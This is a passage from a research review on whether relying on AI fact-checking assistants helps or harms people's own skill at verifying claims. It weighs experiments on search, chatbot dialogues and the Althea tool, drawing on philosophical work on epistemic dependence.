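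### Studies that found no harm, or a benefit

Other experiments have not found these losses. Trattner describes one by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which people made decisions in a changing situation. They did better while they had AI help, but afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, got a more mixed result with 124 people who solved logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in order, and some could give up a few points to see where one object belonged. After the help was removed, people were equally accurate whether they had needed few points to get it, needed many, or never had it. But those who had needed few points took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. Improvement was related to the share of time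 people spent working alone before asking for help. After the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) challenges the critics most directly. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. In a random half of the sessions, students could use an ordinary chatbot however they liked. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

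These students used AI mostly to explain concepts. They spent 12% less time writing than the other group and 10% more time reading and searching, so AI seems to have freed time for learning. But about a third of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them. Their essays were better while they had AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. Some students also broke the rules on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes think this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

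They also pooled 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments where AI could do the practice for learners, as with GPT Base, and gains from those that used AI as a coach. For example, classroom practice with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, and an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam results by 0.34.

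| Study | Random assignment | Last test without AI | Result without AI | What a loss would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes, by class | Same session | 17% lower with GPT Base, level with GPT Tutor | Less learned from practice |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Minutes later | 6 to 17 points lower | Less practice or less patience |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | Same session | About 4 points out of 27 lower | Skill not gained |
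| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Same session | Equally accurate, slower after cheap help | Less learned from practice |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | One week | 5.1 points higher | Less knowledge gained |
| Strömberg and colleagues | No | Two years or more | 18% to 24% lower on entrance exams | Mostly material not learned |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | After AI became routine | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% | Skill lost, or less care taken |

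The two studies that followed people in ordinary schools and hospitals did not assign AI at random, and most of the randomised studies ended within an hour. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that nobody has shown that AI erodes skill formation across a population, and that existing measurements can't settle whether it does. Records of AI use show what people do with the tools, but not whether they could do the same work alone.

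### From fractions and colonoscopies to rumours

Schools require homework, so AI replaced practice that pupils would otherwise have done. Most people check information far less often than pupils do homework. Even in a test, hardly any students in the online nutrition course checked information before their lessons. Somebody who would otherwise have believed the message about cough syrup, or deleted it, loses no practice by asking an assistant.

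People who would otherwise have searched for themselves have the most to lose, because an ordinary search gives them practice in choosing between sources, even if they choose badly. Google's AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary results, so AI seems to replace some reading of sources, although most searches are not attempts to check a claim.

Practice at verification may also teach less than practice at mathematics or programming, because it often comes without feedback. Liu and colleagues showed participants the correct solution whenever they got a fraction problem wrong, and a faulty program usually produces an error message. But a person who decides that a rumour is false may never find out whether that was right. People can therefore repeat a bad habit for years, like the students who trusted any address ending in ".org". Losing such practice would do less harm than losing well-designed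 exercises.

The positive result from Contractor and Reyes applies only partly to verification. Their students learned facts and concepts, which fact-checkers also need, and an assistant could add to a reader's knowledge by explaining what a front group is. But the test did not require students to find evidence or decide which source to trust, so they could have done well without improving at either. The Chinese results are less encouraging even about knowledge, since the largest losses were in social sciences, particularly politics and geography, which can help people judge the news. School exams in these subjects, however, do not test whether pupils can check a story.

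The findings about persistence probably matter more for verification than for school subjects, because pupils have to sit exams but nobody makes a parent check a forwarded message. If assistants make a three-minute search feel too long, people who know how to read laterally may stop doing it. They could still pass a test of verification skills, because a test would give them a reason to make the effort.

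The Polish doctors who performed the colonoscopies differ from ordinary readers because they had years of experience and had to examine every patient, with or without AI. They are more like professional fact-checkers, many of whom now use AI for research. A fact-checker who always starts from an AI summary might get slower at finding sources without one, or less careful, as the doctors may have become. But colleagues, editors and published corrections can expose fact-checkers' mistakes, which should help them notice if their skills are declining.

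## The case that relying on a good checker is enough

The optimists and the critics both assume that ordinary readers should be able to check claims. A third view is that most readers don't need to, because people already depend on others for nearly everything they know, and a reliable assistant is one more source worth depending on. The parent worried about cough syrup relied on a laboratory to test it for poison and a regulator to publish the result, and only had to find out what the notice said. If an assistant can report that accurately, the parent seems to lose nothing by asking it.

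### Believing things without evidence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

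Hardwig argues that people can have good reason to believe a claim without having evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else has that evidence. This kind of reason is odd because it isn't evidence for the claim itself and doesn't strengthen the case for it. But if such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

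Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 years of labour, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the illness and make their own diagnosis. Laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is good. He makes an exception for experts who are biased, lying or protecting their colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thinks laypeople should suspend judgment if they can.

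Hardwig's experts earned their authority through long inquiry, but an assistant that answers a parent's question about cough syrup has not tested the syrup itself. At best it connects the parent to the regulator, as a family doctor connects a patient to a heart specialist. Hardwig accepts such chains, but only if they end with someone who has the evidence. The parent also needs some reason to think the assistant reports the regulator's findings correctly.

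### "Do your own research"

The opposite advice, "do your own research", has become an internet slogan. In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) report that the earliest user they could find was the American conspiracy theorist Bill Cooper, who told his audience to "believe nothing until you can prove it". The attitude is much older than the slogan. The motto of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, means "take nobody's word for it".

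People who "do their own research" often work hard at it. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, describes online groups that opposed COVID-19 measures and taught their members to analyse county figures on masks and infections. The groups sometimes banned links to outsiders' interpretations. Levy thinks such research misleads people because expertise is narrow. Even a specialist in one branch of neuroscience may be unable to assess claims in another, and an amateur has to judge between rival accounts without knowing what either has left out. *Playing the Expert* (2023) calls much of this research "epistemic cosplay", in which people repeat the arguments of experts they have chosen and feel that they are doing research themselves.

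A little experience can make the problem worse. Ballantyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which people used imperfect information about symptoms to decide whether patients were ill. The participants started cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble". More research does not always correct this overconfidence. Amateur mathematicians have spent decades trying to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, although a nineteenth-century proof shows that this is impossible.

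Levy recommends that people explore science to understand it, but treat any conflict with the experts as probably their own mistake. For example, a pupil whose spring stretches the wrong amount in a school experiment shouldn't conclude that the laws of physics have failed. Levy also claims that amateurs rarely do better than even an unreliable authority, but he supports this with arguments and examples rather than data comparing the two.

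### When searching makes people believe false stories

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the best experimental support for this scepticism. In the first of its five experiments, 3,006 Americans judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. Published fact-checks of such new stories would have been rare, so six professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles at the same time, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

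The second experiment had people judge an article, search, and judge it again. The third repeated this with the same articles three to six months after publication, when better information should have been available. The fourth used articles about COVID-19, and the fifth used a browser extension to record the first ten Google results people saw.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in share of false articles rated true, in points | Change in share of true articles rated true, in points |
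|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles | Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. Same articles, months later | Before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | Before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. New articles, with browser records | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment, and by about a fifth in each of the first four. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called an article true changed their answer to false.

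Poor search results probably explain much of this. Reliable outlets have often published little about new or obscure false stories, so unreliable ones fill the results, a problem researchers call a data void. The unreliable outlets also copy each other, which makes a false story look corroborated. In the fifth experiment, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

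The increase in belief came mainly from people who saw unreliable results. Those who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who had not searched. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers could not randomly assign search results, and people who got bad ones may already have been more credulous.

The words people typed greatly affected the results they got. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap came from searches that returned the original article, but excluding that article still left figures of 57% and 18%. One article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of those that mentioned only "famine"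 did.

The harm looks smaller once true articles are included. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so discernment improved slightly. Discernment fell in the other three, but each person in those experiments judged the same article twice, and people may change their minds on a second look even without searching. If searching affected someone as it did the people in the first experiment, and they read 95 true articles and five false ones, they would believe about seven more of the true articles and fewer than one more of the false ones. The benefit outweighs the harm unless the false article is about medicine.

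Searching can also make people more doubtful. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. This may be because plenty of good information about those videos' claims was easy to find.

None of these experiments compared searching with asking an AI assistant. They show that untrained searching can mislead people, which is also a reason to teach them to search better. An assistant might avoid this problem by rewording the question, or it might be misled in the same way if it searches for the rumour's own phrases.

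### The cost of checking and the calculator comparison

Even a skilled searcher would need a lot of time to check every claim. Checker A, one of the professionals in the Stanford study, took just over two minutes to work out who was behind a misleading website. At that speed, checking 40 factual claims a day would take about 80 minutes. At ten minutes per claim, it would take nearly seven hours. Most people would reasonably prefer to spend that time with their children, or to check only the two or three claims that affect a decision.

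A calculator saves time, and few adults regret no longer doing long division by hand. Trattner argues that AI systems are valuable partly because they remove unnecessary work. On this account, making users do more is worthwhile only if it gives them practice at something they will need later. Just as a shopkeeper with a calculator rarely needs long division, a reader with a good assistant might rarely need to compare sources.

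But a calculator almost always gives the right answer to the sum a person enters, while assistants still get some claims wrong. A rough estimate will often expose a mistyped number, and anyone who doubts the result can work it out on paper. The parent cannot use a rough estimate to check whether a recall covers two batches or the whole brand. Some questions also have no settled answer, because the evidence conflicts or does not exist yet.

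Another difference is that nobody profits from convincing the public of a wrong answer in arithmetic, whereas a manufacturer may profit if an assistant repeats its account of a recall, and a government may want one to repeat its account of a protest. The comparison with calculators therefore supports sparing people tedious work, but gives little support for trusting an assistant as readily as a calculator. Schools that allow calculators still teach arithmetic so that pupils know which sum to enter.

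### Whether a correct answer is enough

Some philosophers would object to this dependence even if the assistant never made a mistake. The philosopher Catherine Elgin developed an account of epistemic agency, which means taking an active part in forming and assessing one's own views. Churina and colleagues apply her account to AI and conclude that a system that gives users a correct verdict replaces their judgment instead of supporting it.

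According to a review of Elgin's book *True Enough*, she thinks people should accept only what they could defend and endorse as members of a community that sets its own standards of inquiry. A parent who had only a verdict could tell a worried relative little more than that it came from an AI, while one who had read the regulator's notice could explain which batches it lists and why the regulator is in a position to know.

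Elgin's standard allows plenty of dependence. The review notes that she gives a role to testimony and the division of intellectual labour, and New Books Network's *Catherine Elgin, "Epistemic Ecology"* describes her more recent argument that autonomy and dependence reinforce each other. People learn from shared standards for correcting mistakes, then help maintain them. An assistant's short summary of the notice, with a link, might be enough for the parent to take part in this, provided they read it.

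Other defences of intellectual autonomy are also more modest than the slogan "do your own research". Levy notes that the best-known account, by Linda Zagzebski, treats autonomy as actively resolving conflicts between one's beliefs. People can do that while accepting what experts tell them. Few philosophers still equate autonomy with self-reliance. In *Against intellectual autonomy*, Levy argues that even the term "intellectual autonomy" is misleading, because good thinking is mostly thinking with others and responding intelligently to what they say.

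The more practical worry is that people who rely on a checker may not understand the subject. Levy accepts that people can know something on an expert's word without being able to explain it, and that their own reading can help them explain it. If the parent learns that a fault on one production line contaminated the two batches, they can see why an older bottle is probably safe. With only the verdict, they would have to ask again. This hardly matters for most rumours, but voters who know only the verdicts on a dozen claims about immigration may still not understand immigration policy.

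### When everyone makes the same mistake

Relying on an assistant can be sensible for one person but risky for a whole society. Suppose 1,000 people judge claims separately, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. About 200 of them will be wrong about any given claim, and the other 800 can argue with them. If they all instead accept the verdicts of one assistant that is right 95% of the time, the number who are wrong about a claim falls to 50 on average. But all 1,000 will be wrong together about one claim in 20, with no one left to object.

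Real readers tend to make the same mistakes, since unreliable outlets copy one another and many people read the same ones. The example therefore makes the old situation look safer than it was. Several assistants would help only if they made different mistakes. Three assistants that relied on the same newspaper story about the syrup would all repeat its errors. Someone trying to spread the rumour would also need to mislead only a few assistants, rather than many readers who each searched separately.

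Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that public officials must rely on experts, but that deferring to them tends to close off debate. Willard does not think the answer is for everyone to master complex fields.

Outsiders sometimes correct experts or improve their work. Levy's examples include AIDS activists who learned enough virology to influence medical research, and indigenous people with knowledge of land and medicinal plants that scientists lacked. He also concedes that findings in psychology and other sciences recently proved less reliable than experts in those fields had believed. But he expects most amateurs to do worse than the experts, and he is probably right. Even so, a society benefits if a few people keep investigating, even when most of them find nothing.

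### Choosing whom to trust

People have to find a good checker before they can defer to one. Hardwig admits that laypeople can spot only the more obvious quacks and have to ask other experts about the rest. Ballantyne and colleagues recommend "humble inquiry", in which people ask whether they are competent to answer a question before trying, and consult an expert if they are not. Someone still in the beginner's bubble may wrongly judge themselves competent.

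Levy says everyone sometimes needs to do "shallow research", which means consulting reliable sources written for non-experts in order to decide whom to believe. A reader unsure about David Irving, who denied the Holocaust, might look him up on Wikipedia and read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans, but does not need to visit the German archives.

This is very close to lateral reading, which is also a way to choose whom to trust. Checker C in the Stanford study assessed the American College of Pediatricians, not the research on bullying. Most of the Stanford students were also willing to defer to doctors, but they chose the wrong ones. So the third view still requires verification skills, but it replaces weighing evidence with choosing a source, which is most of what courses in lateral reading already teach.

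A good assistant could make this choice less frequent, because a person might settle on one assistant and use it for years. The choice would then matter more, and the user would need to know how the assistant had performed in independent tests and which kinds of claim it checked poorly. For example, a parent who phones a local school about a rumour has better evidence than any assistant can find online.

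Defenders of reliance therefore have to accept that some people must still be able to check the checker. Testers need to establish the right answers without it, or they would only be measuring whether its answers are consistent. Reporters and regulators have to produce the evidence it draws on, and that work costs money. If assistants reduce visits to news sites, as Google's AI summaries appear to do, they may weaken the sources they draw on. It is unclear how many independent checkers a society needs, but it is certainly fewer than everyone, just as most people can safely use a lift they could not inspect.

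Critics have to accept that nobody can verify everything, and that teaching people to try would leave many of them worse informed. Even the fact-checkers at Stanford stopped checking when they reached a source they trusted. The pupils in Bihar became better at judging health rumours, and one thing they learned was to ask a community health worker.

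## Whether any skill remains when the assistant is taken away

People who are happy to rely on an assistant will still sometimes have to judge a claim without one, perhaps because the rumour is an hour old or concerns a single school. In most studies of AI fact-checking, researchers test people only while they have the assistant, but in three studies from 2026 they also took it away and tested people on new claims. In all three, people scored much higher with the assistant than without it, but none has shown that using it made them better at judging new claims later. It is less clear whether using it made them worse.

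### A month of discussing headlines

The longest of these studies, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), ran for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. It adapted for news the instructions that had made a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories in the 2024 experiments. Participants saw a picture with a headline and decided whether the pair was real or fabricated. The pairs included a real one showing the wreckage of an airliner reassembled in a hangar and a fabricated one showing violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage.

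The study had three sessions of about 40 minutes, two weeks apart. In each session, people first judged four pairs alone. They then discussed the same four with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new pairs alone. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. It argued with people who were wrong and agreed with people who were right. The researchers had tried it on 55 pairs beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong, so its advice should nearly always have been good.

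People mostly took that advice. Those who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who began with a right one kept it in 99%.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Same pairs, after discussion against before it | +21.3 |
| New pairs just after using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 |
| New pairs before using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 (could be chance) |

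The fall of 15.3 points was measured at the end of each session, minutes after people had used the chatbot. The pairs at the start of each session are a fairer measure of lasting skill, because by then people had gone two weeks without this chatbot. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 6.8 points, with an uncertainty interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. By the last session, people had discussed eight pairs with an accurate chatbot, which had probably improved their accuracy by less than two points, if at all.

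The decline at the end of the sessions came almost entirely from fabricated news pairs. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real pairs hardly changed. People had therefore become worse at telling the two apart, at least at that moment. If they had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more of the real pairs too.

### Why the decline is hard to explain

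Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. People who spent a month judging pictures on their own might have declined just as much. Trattner also notes that the lack of such a group limits what the study can show about cause, and the researchers say future work needs one.

They suggest that tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot explains part of the fall, since scores at the start of the next session had dropped less. Tiredness alone would lower the final scores in every session, including the first, so it could explain a decline from week to week only if people grew less patient each time. That is plausible in a paid online study that repeats the same task.

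The test was also short. Each person judged four new pairs at the end of a session, so a drop of 15.3 points amounts to about 0.6 of a pair per person. The pool contained only 49 pairs, and a few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could have produced some of the drop. Of the 105 people who started, 28 left early and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks.

The study tested a narrower skill than verification. The chatbot searched the web for each headline, but the unassisted test asked people whether a picture and headline looked genuine. Someone who had learned from the chatbot to search for a second report would have had little chance to show it.

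Some participants believed that they had learned to verify information. By the end, 18 of the 67 had moved from scepticism to confidence in the chatbot, and one of them reported learning from it to compare many credible sources. The average scores do not support this belief. Another participant said of the chatbot's checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

The researchers also looked for styles of conversation that went with better judgment later. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse on fake pairs during the discussion (a correlation of −0.18) and better on new ones afterwards (0.29), as research on desirable difficulties would predict. But the later correlation was barely statistically significant, and because the researchers began with 21 conversational strategies, chance alone could easily produce one such result. Guiding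 questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people judged fakes before using the chatbot in each session. Perhaps people who were already good at the task prompted the chatbot to ask more questions.

### Summaries, guided exploration and searching alone

The Althea experiment is much larger than the MIT study and has the comparison group that study lacks. Churina and colleagues recruited 961 American adults online and divided them into four groups. One group received an AI summary with a suggested verdict and its sources. Another explored each claim with Althea's four buttons. A third, the self-search group, checked claims however they liked, and the control group read unrelated news. Everyone judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. About ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without Althea.

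| Group | Accuracy at first | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

The AI groups lost most of their advantage even on claims they had already checked. Among people who returned, the summary group had started 27 points ahead of the control group and was about eight points ahead ten days later. The effects of the dialogues about conspiracy theories had lasted better, perhaps because each person spent several minutes discussing a single belief that mattered to them. The control group's score on the repeated claims also fell, by nearly nine points, although nobody had told them anything about those claims. Most of the claims the paper lists were false, so familiarity may have made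 them seem more believable.

On new claims, neither AI group did better than people who had read unrelated news. Because the researchers assigned these three groups at random, this is the strongest evidence so far that a session with an accurate assistant teaches little about checking the next claim. The AI groups did not do clearly worse either, which is evidence against a large immediate harm. The reported test statistics imply an uncertainty of about eight points in each direction, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or loss.

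Just after using Althea, the AI groups rated their confidence at about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Ten days later, their confidence in judging the repeated claims had fallen to about the control group's level, so they did not keep a false sense of mastery.

### Whether guided exploration withheld the verdict

The two versions of Althea were supposed to show whether it helps to let users reach their own conclusions. Churina and colleagues first describe the guided exploration version as giving no verdict, but when they discuss the results, they say its users received one after reviewing the evidence.

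A sample conversation in the appendix fits the later description better. It concerns a claim that Duolingo, a language-learning app, had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. The participant said that a social media post was a weak source. Althea then showed its interim decision, "Not Enough Evidence". When the participant asked about fact-checks, Althea showed a rating of "True" from the fact-checking site Snopes. The model's instructions were to be decisive and to avoid the "Not Enough Evidence" label unless it truly could not decide.

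The summary group could also explore further, and its members used an average of 3.1 of five possible strategies, compared with 4.0 in the guided group. The groups therefore differed mainly in when they saw a conclusion and how much the system encouraged them to explore before the end. Both groups did equally well later, but that is little evidence about the effect of an assistant that never gives a verdict.

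The paper reports that guided exploration had one lasting benefit, a habit of using more strategies, but its measure of persistence cannot show this. The researchers measured the size of the change between the end of the first session and the follow-up, regardless of direction, so a group that had dropped the habit completely would also get a high score. Using more strategies in the first session also did not predict better accuracy ten days later.

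### Why searching alone may look better than it is

The self-search group scored about 16 points higher on new claims than the control group, which appears to favor practice without AI. Churina and colleagues attribute the difference to desirable difficulties and the generation effect, since people in this group had to produce their own verdicts. Several features of the study make that explanation less certain.

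The researchers assigned 640 people at random to the two AI groups and the control group, and only later recruited 321 people for self-search. The new recruits resembled the others in age, gender, education and party, but they may not have been equally good at judging claims. The groups also may not have practised on the same claims. The paper describes the material as the same, but the one self-search claim it prints, about 617 drug arrests, is missing from its list of ten experimental claims.

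People in the self-search group were also free to use AI. The instructions invited them to use "any websites, tools, or strategies you would normally use", and for many Americans that now includes a chatbot. The researchers didn't record what people consulted, so the experiment can't separate those who used an assistant from those who didn't. The group's results show what happens when people check a claim in their own way, with or without an assistant.

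Their scores also changed surprisingly little when the tools were gone. Those who returned had averaged 75.8% with the whole web available and 77.1% on new claims without it. The new claims did not seem much easier, as the control group scored 58.2% on the first set and 61.4% on the new one. Losing access to evidence should have lowered scores. Perhaps a single session taught people enough to make up for the loss, or perhaps some of them searched the web again, which an online survey cannot easily prevent. If practice had left people with a habit of looking things up, that would be valuable, but it would not show that they had become better at judging claims from memory and reasoning alone.

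Another reason for caution is that the advantage is large for such a short experiment. It is roughly half a standard deviation, although sessions typically lasted 14 minutes and gave people no correct answers to learn from. By comparison, six hours of teaching in Bihar improved discernment by 0.32 standard deviations. The self-search group also had a shorter follow-up test, judging only the five new claims while the others judged five familiar ones as well.

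Searching may also have been unusually helpful in the Althea experiment, because professional fact-checkers had already examined nearly all of the claims, so a search could often turn up a reliable answer. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching raised belief in false articles.

### Two ways to measure what an assistant leaves behind

Part of the difficulty in reading these studies is that they measure several things at once. Trattner proposes two measures that separate what earlier practice changed from what the tool contributes now. The Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE, compares how well people judge new claims after a delay, without AI, depending on how they practised:

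ETE = E[Y_later(AI practice) − Y_later(comparison)]

Here Y is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, and E means the average over people and claims. Nobody can practise both ways at once, so researchers assign people to groups at random and compare the groups.

Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC, concerns the period right after practice. Researchers give people new claims and let chance decide whether the tool is available for each judgment:

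TRC = E[Y_now(tool available) − Y_now(tool unavailable)]

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The ETE is therefore 70 − 70 = 0 points compared with practice without AI, and 70 − 60 = 10 points compared with no practice. If the TRC is 20 points, this is what Trattner calls "verification on loan", where the tool gives people a considerable advantage while they have it but leaves them no better off than ordinary practice would have.

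The name Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is a little misleading, because a high value does not mean that anyone has lost a skill. If a company replaces a mediocre assistant with an excellent one, the TRC rises even though users are as capable as before. It could also rise while users' own ability improves, if the tool improves faster.

Althea's results on new claims give these estimates of the ETE:

| Practice | Against self-search | Against unrelated news |
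|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 60.8 − 77.1 = −16.3 points | 60.8 − 61.4 = −0.6 points |
| Guided exploration | 58.7 − 77.1 = −18.4 points | 58.7 − 61.4 = −2.7 points |

The comparisons with unrelated news are based on random assignment, though people could still drop out. Because the comparisons with self-search are not randomized, they cannot show that Althea reduced people's learning by 16 or 18 points.

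Neither Althea nor the MIT study measured the TRC. The summary group's accuracy fell from 84.0% with Althea to 60.8% without it, but the second test came ten days later and used different claims. The MIT study measured its 21.3-point gain by asking people about the same picture twice, and some might have changed their minds on a second look even without the chatbot.

### How much dropout could matter

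In the self-search group, 45.8% came back for the second session, compared with 70.6% of the summary group. If the people who found the task hard stayed away, the average of those who returned would be too high.

If self-search had kept as many people as the summary group, about 25 more of every 100 people who started would have returned. The size of the advantage would then depend on how well those 25 did.

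| Assumed accuracy of the extra returners | Self-search average | Advantage over the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| 77.1%, the same as those who returned | 77.1% | 16.3 points |
| 72.3%, slightly weaker | 75.4% | 14.6 points |
| 61.4%, the same as the control group | 71.6% | 10.8 points |
| 50% | 67.6% | 6.8 points |
| 30.7% | 60.8% | None |

The missing people would have had to score slightly worse than random guessing among the three answers to erase the advantage, which seems unlikely. In the first session, those who did not return had scored 71.0%, 4.8 points below those who did, and that difference could be due to chance. If the gap had been the same in the second session, as in the second row, dropout would explain less than two points of the advantage.

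Churina and colleagues also tried a harsher correction, removing the best scores from the self-search group until its size matched what a proportional loss would imply. For the comparison with the summary group, this meant discarding about 35% of the scores. The remaining people averaged 64.9%, only 4.1 points above the summary group, and chance could explain a difference that small. However, the discarded scores were real, and removing so many of the best ones assumes that dropout was very lopsided.

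Dropout therefore probably explains some but not all of the gap. The separate recruitment and the freedom to use any tool are bigger problems, because no recalculation can correct for them. A new experiment would have to randomly assign people to self-search and record where they looked.

### Seeing the evidence first

Trattner's own trial comes closer to this design. Trattner and collaborators randomly assigned 552 American adults to three groups, each of which practised on ten health claims. One group used an answer-first assistant, another used an evidence-first assistant that asked for their judgment before giving its verdict, and the third had sources but no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 people (86%) returned and judged 16 new claims using evidence cards, with no AI answer.

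In the trial, the evidence-first group did not do better on the new claims, although it should have if committing to a judgment builds skill. The odds ratio was 0.791 (95% interval 0.624 to 1.002), where a value below 1 favours the answer-first group. If the answer-first group had judged 70% of the new claims correctly, the evidence-first group would have judged about 65% correctly, with an interval from about 59% to just over 70%.

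These figures largely rule out a meaningful evidence-first advantage, but they do not establish a disadvantage. Trattner also tested whether the two groups were practically equal, defined as within five percentage points of each other, but the result was inconclusive. The groups differed in when they saw the verdict, but also in their chances to revise their answers and in how much feedback they received. The finding therefore counts against one evidence-first procedure, tested in a single round of practice on health claims.

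Before the delay, the trial also tested how much people depended on the assistant. The answer-first group judged 88.6% of claims correctly with it and 69.2% without it, a drop of about 19 points. The evidence-first group dropped about 28 points, from 92.1% to 64.3%. Trattner does not treat these differences as valid measurements of the Tool-Removal Cost. Everyone had help with the first four claims and none with the last four, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later scores.

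Every group in the trial practised, so the trial cannot show whether the AI groups learned anything. Trattner has published these results only as a short illustration and leaves the full analysis to a separate manuscript. That analysis will include a comparison with people who practised without AI, which will matter most for the dispute between the optimists and the critics.

### A theory of why accurate help leaves so little

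The assistants in these studies were almost always right, which may partly explain why people learned little from them. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) argues that people learn to judge evidence mainly by trying to do it themselves. Trattner calls such an attempt a check, and it counts even if the person reaches the wrong conclusion, as long as a correct explanation follows.

When a sports drink is said to improve the performance of adults who rarely exercise, but has only been tested in trained athletes, the right response is to withhold judgment. A person who works this out has recognized that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study, a rule that also applies to claims about reading apps or medicines. Someone who copies the assistant's verdict of "insufficient evidence" gets the same mark without using the rule.

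Rules like this can last. Trattner cites trials in Uganda that taught children at school, and parents through a podcast, to assess claims about medical treatments. The lessons still helped both groups a year later. The absence of a benefit after ten days may therefore have more to do with how people practised than with how quickly they forget.

In the theory, the chance that somebody makes a check, q, depends on the task and on how reliable the assistant seems:

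q = T + (1 − T) × h(ρ)

T is 1 if a person cannot complete the task by copying the verdict, and 0 if copying is enough. The assistant's perceived reliability is ρ, and h(ρ) is the chance that a person checks voluntarily, which falls as ρ rises. When T = 1, q is also 1, so in theory everyone who takes the task seriously has to check. For the sports drink, such a task might ask which change to the trial would alter the right response. Testing adults who rarely exercise would alter it, but running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight would not.

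With an ordinary request for a verdict, T is 0 and everything depends on trust. People start from what they have heard about the assistant and adjust as they see its verdicts turn out right or wrong:

ρ = (κρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability that people were told to expect, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, m is the number that proved right, and κ is the number of verdicts that the initial statement counts for. Suppose a notice says that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a user gives that notice the weight of ten verdicts. After 24 correct verdicts in a row, perceived reliability is (10 × 0.8 + 24) ÷ (10 + 24), or about 94%. The warning then has little remaining effect, and the user has little reason to check.

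An assistant that is always right may teach people less than one that is sometimes wrong, because people stop checking it. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. The three experiments could not test it, since all used assistants that made few or no mistakes. Althea was right about all ten claims in the researchers' comparison with other tools, and Trattner's assistant displayed only correct answers.

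Nobody has tested the theory on people yet. Trattner ran it as a simulation with 1,000 sets of assumptions about how people learn and forget. In a typical run, simulated users checked 16% of claims with an assistant they believed to be always right, and 57% with one that sometimes erred. Three months later, users of the erring assistant were 3.6 percentage points more accurate on new claims. A task that required checking produced a gain of 5.8 points even with a perfect assistant. These gains follow from the assumptions, especially that reading an explanation without checking teaches very little. Beginners can learn a good deal from worked examples, and the more they learn this way, the smaller the gains become.

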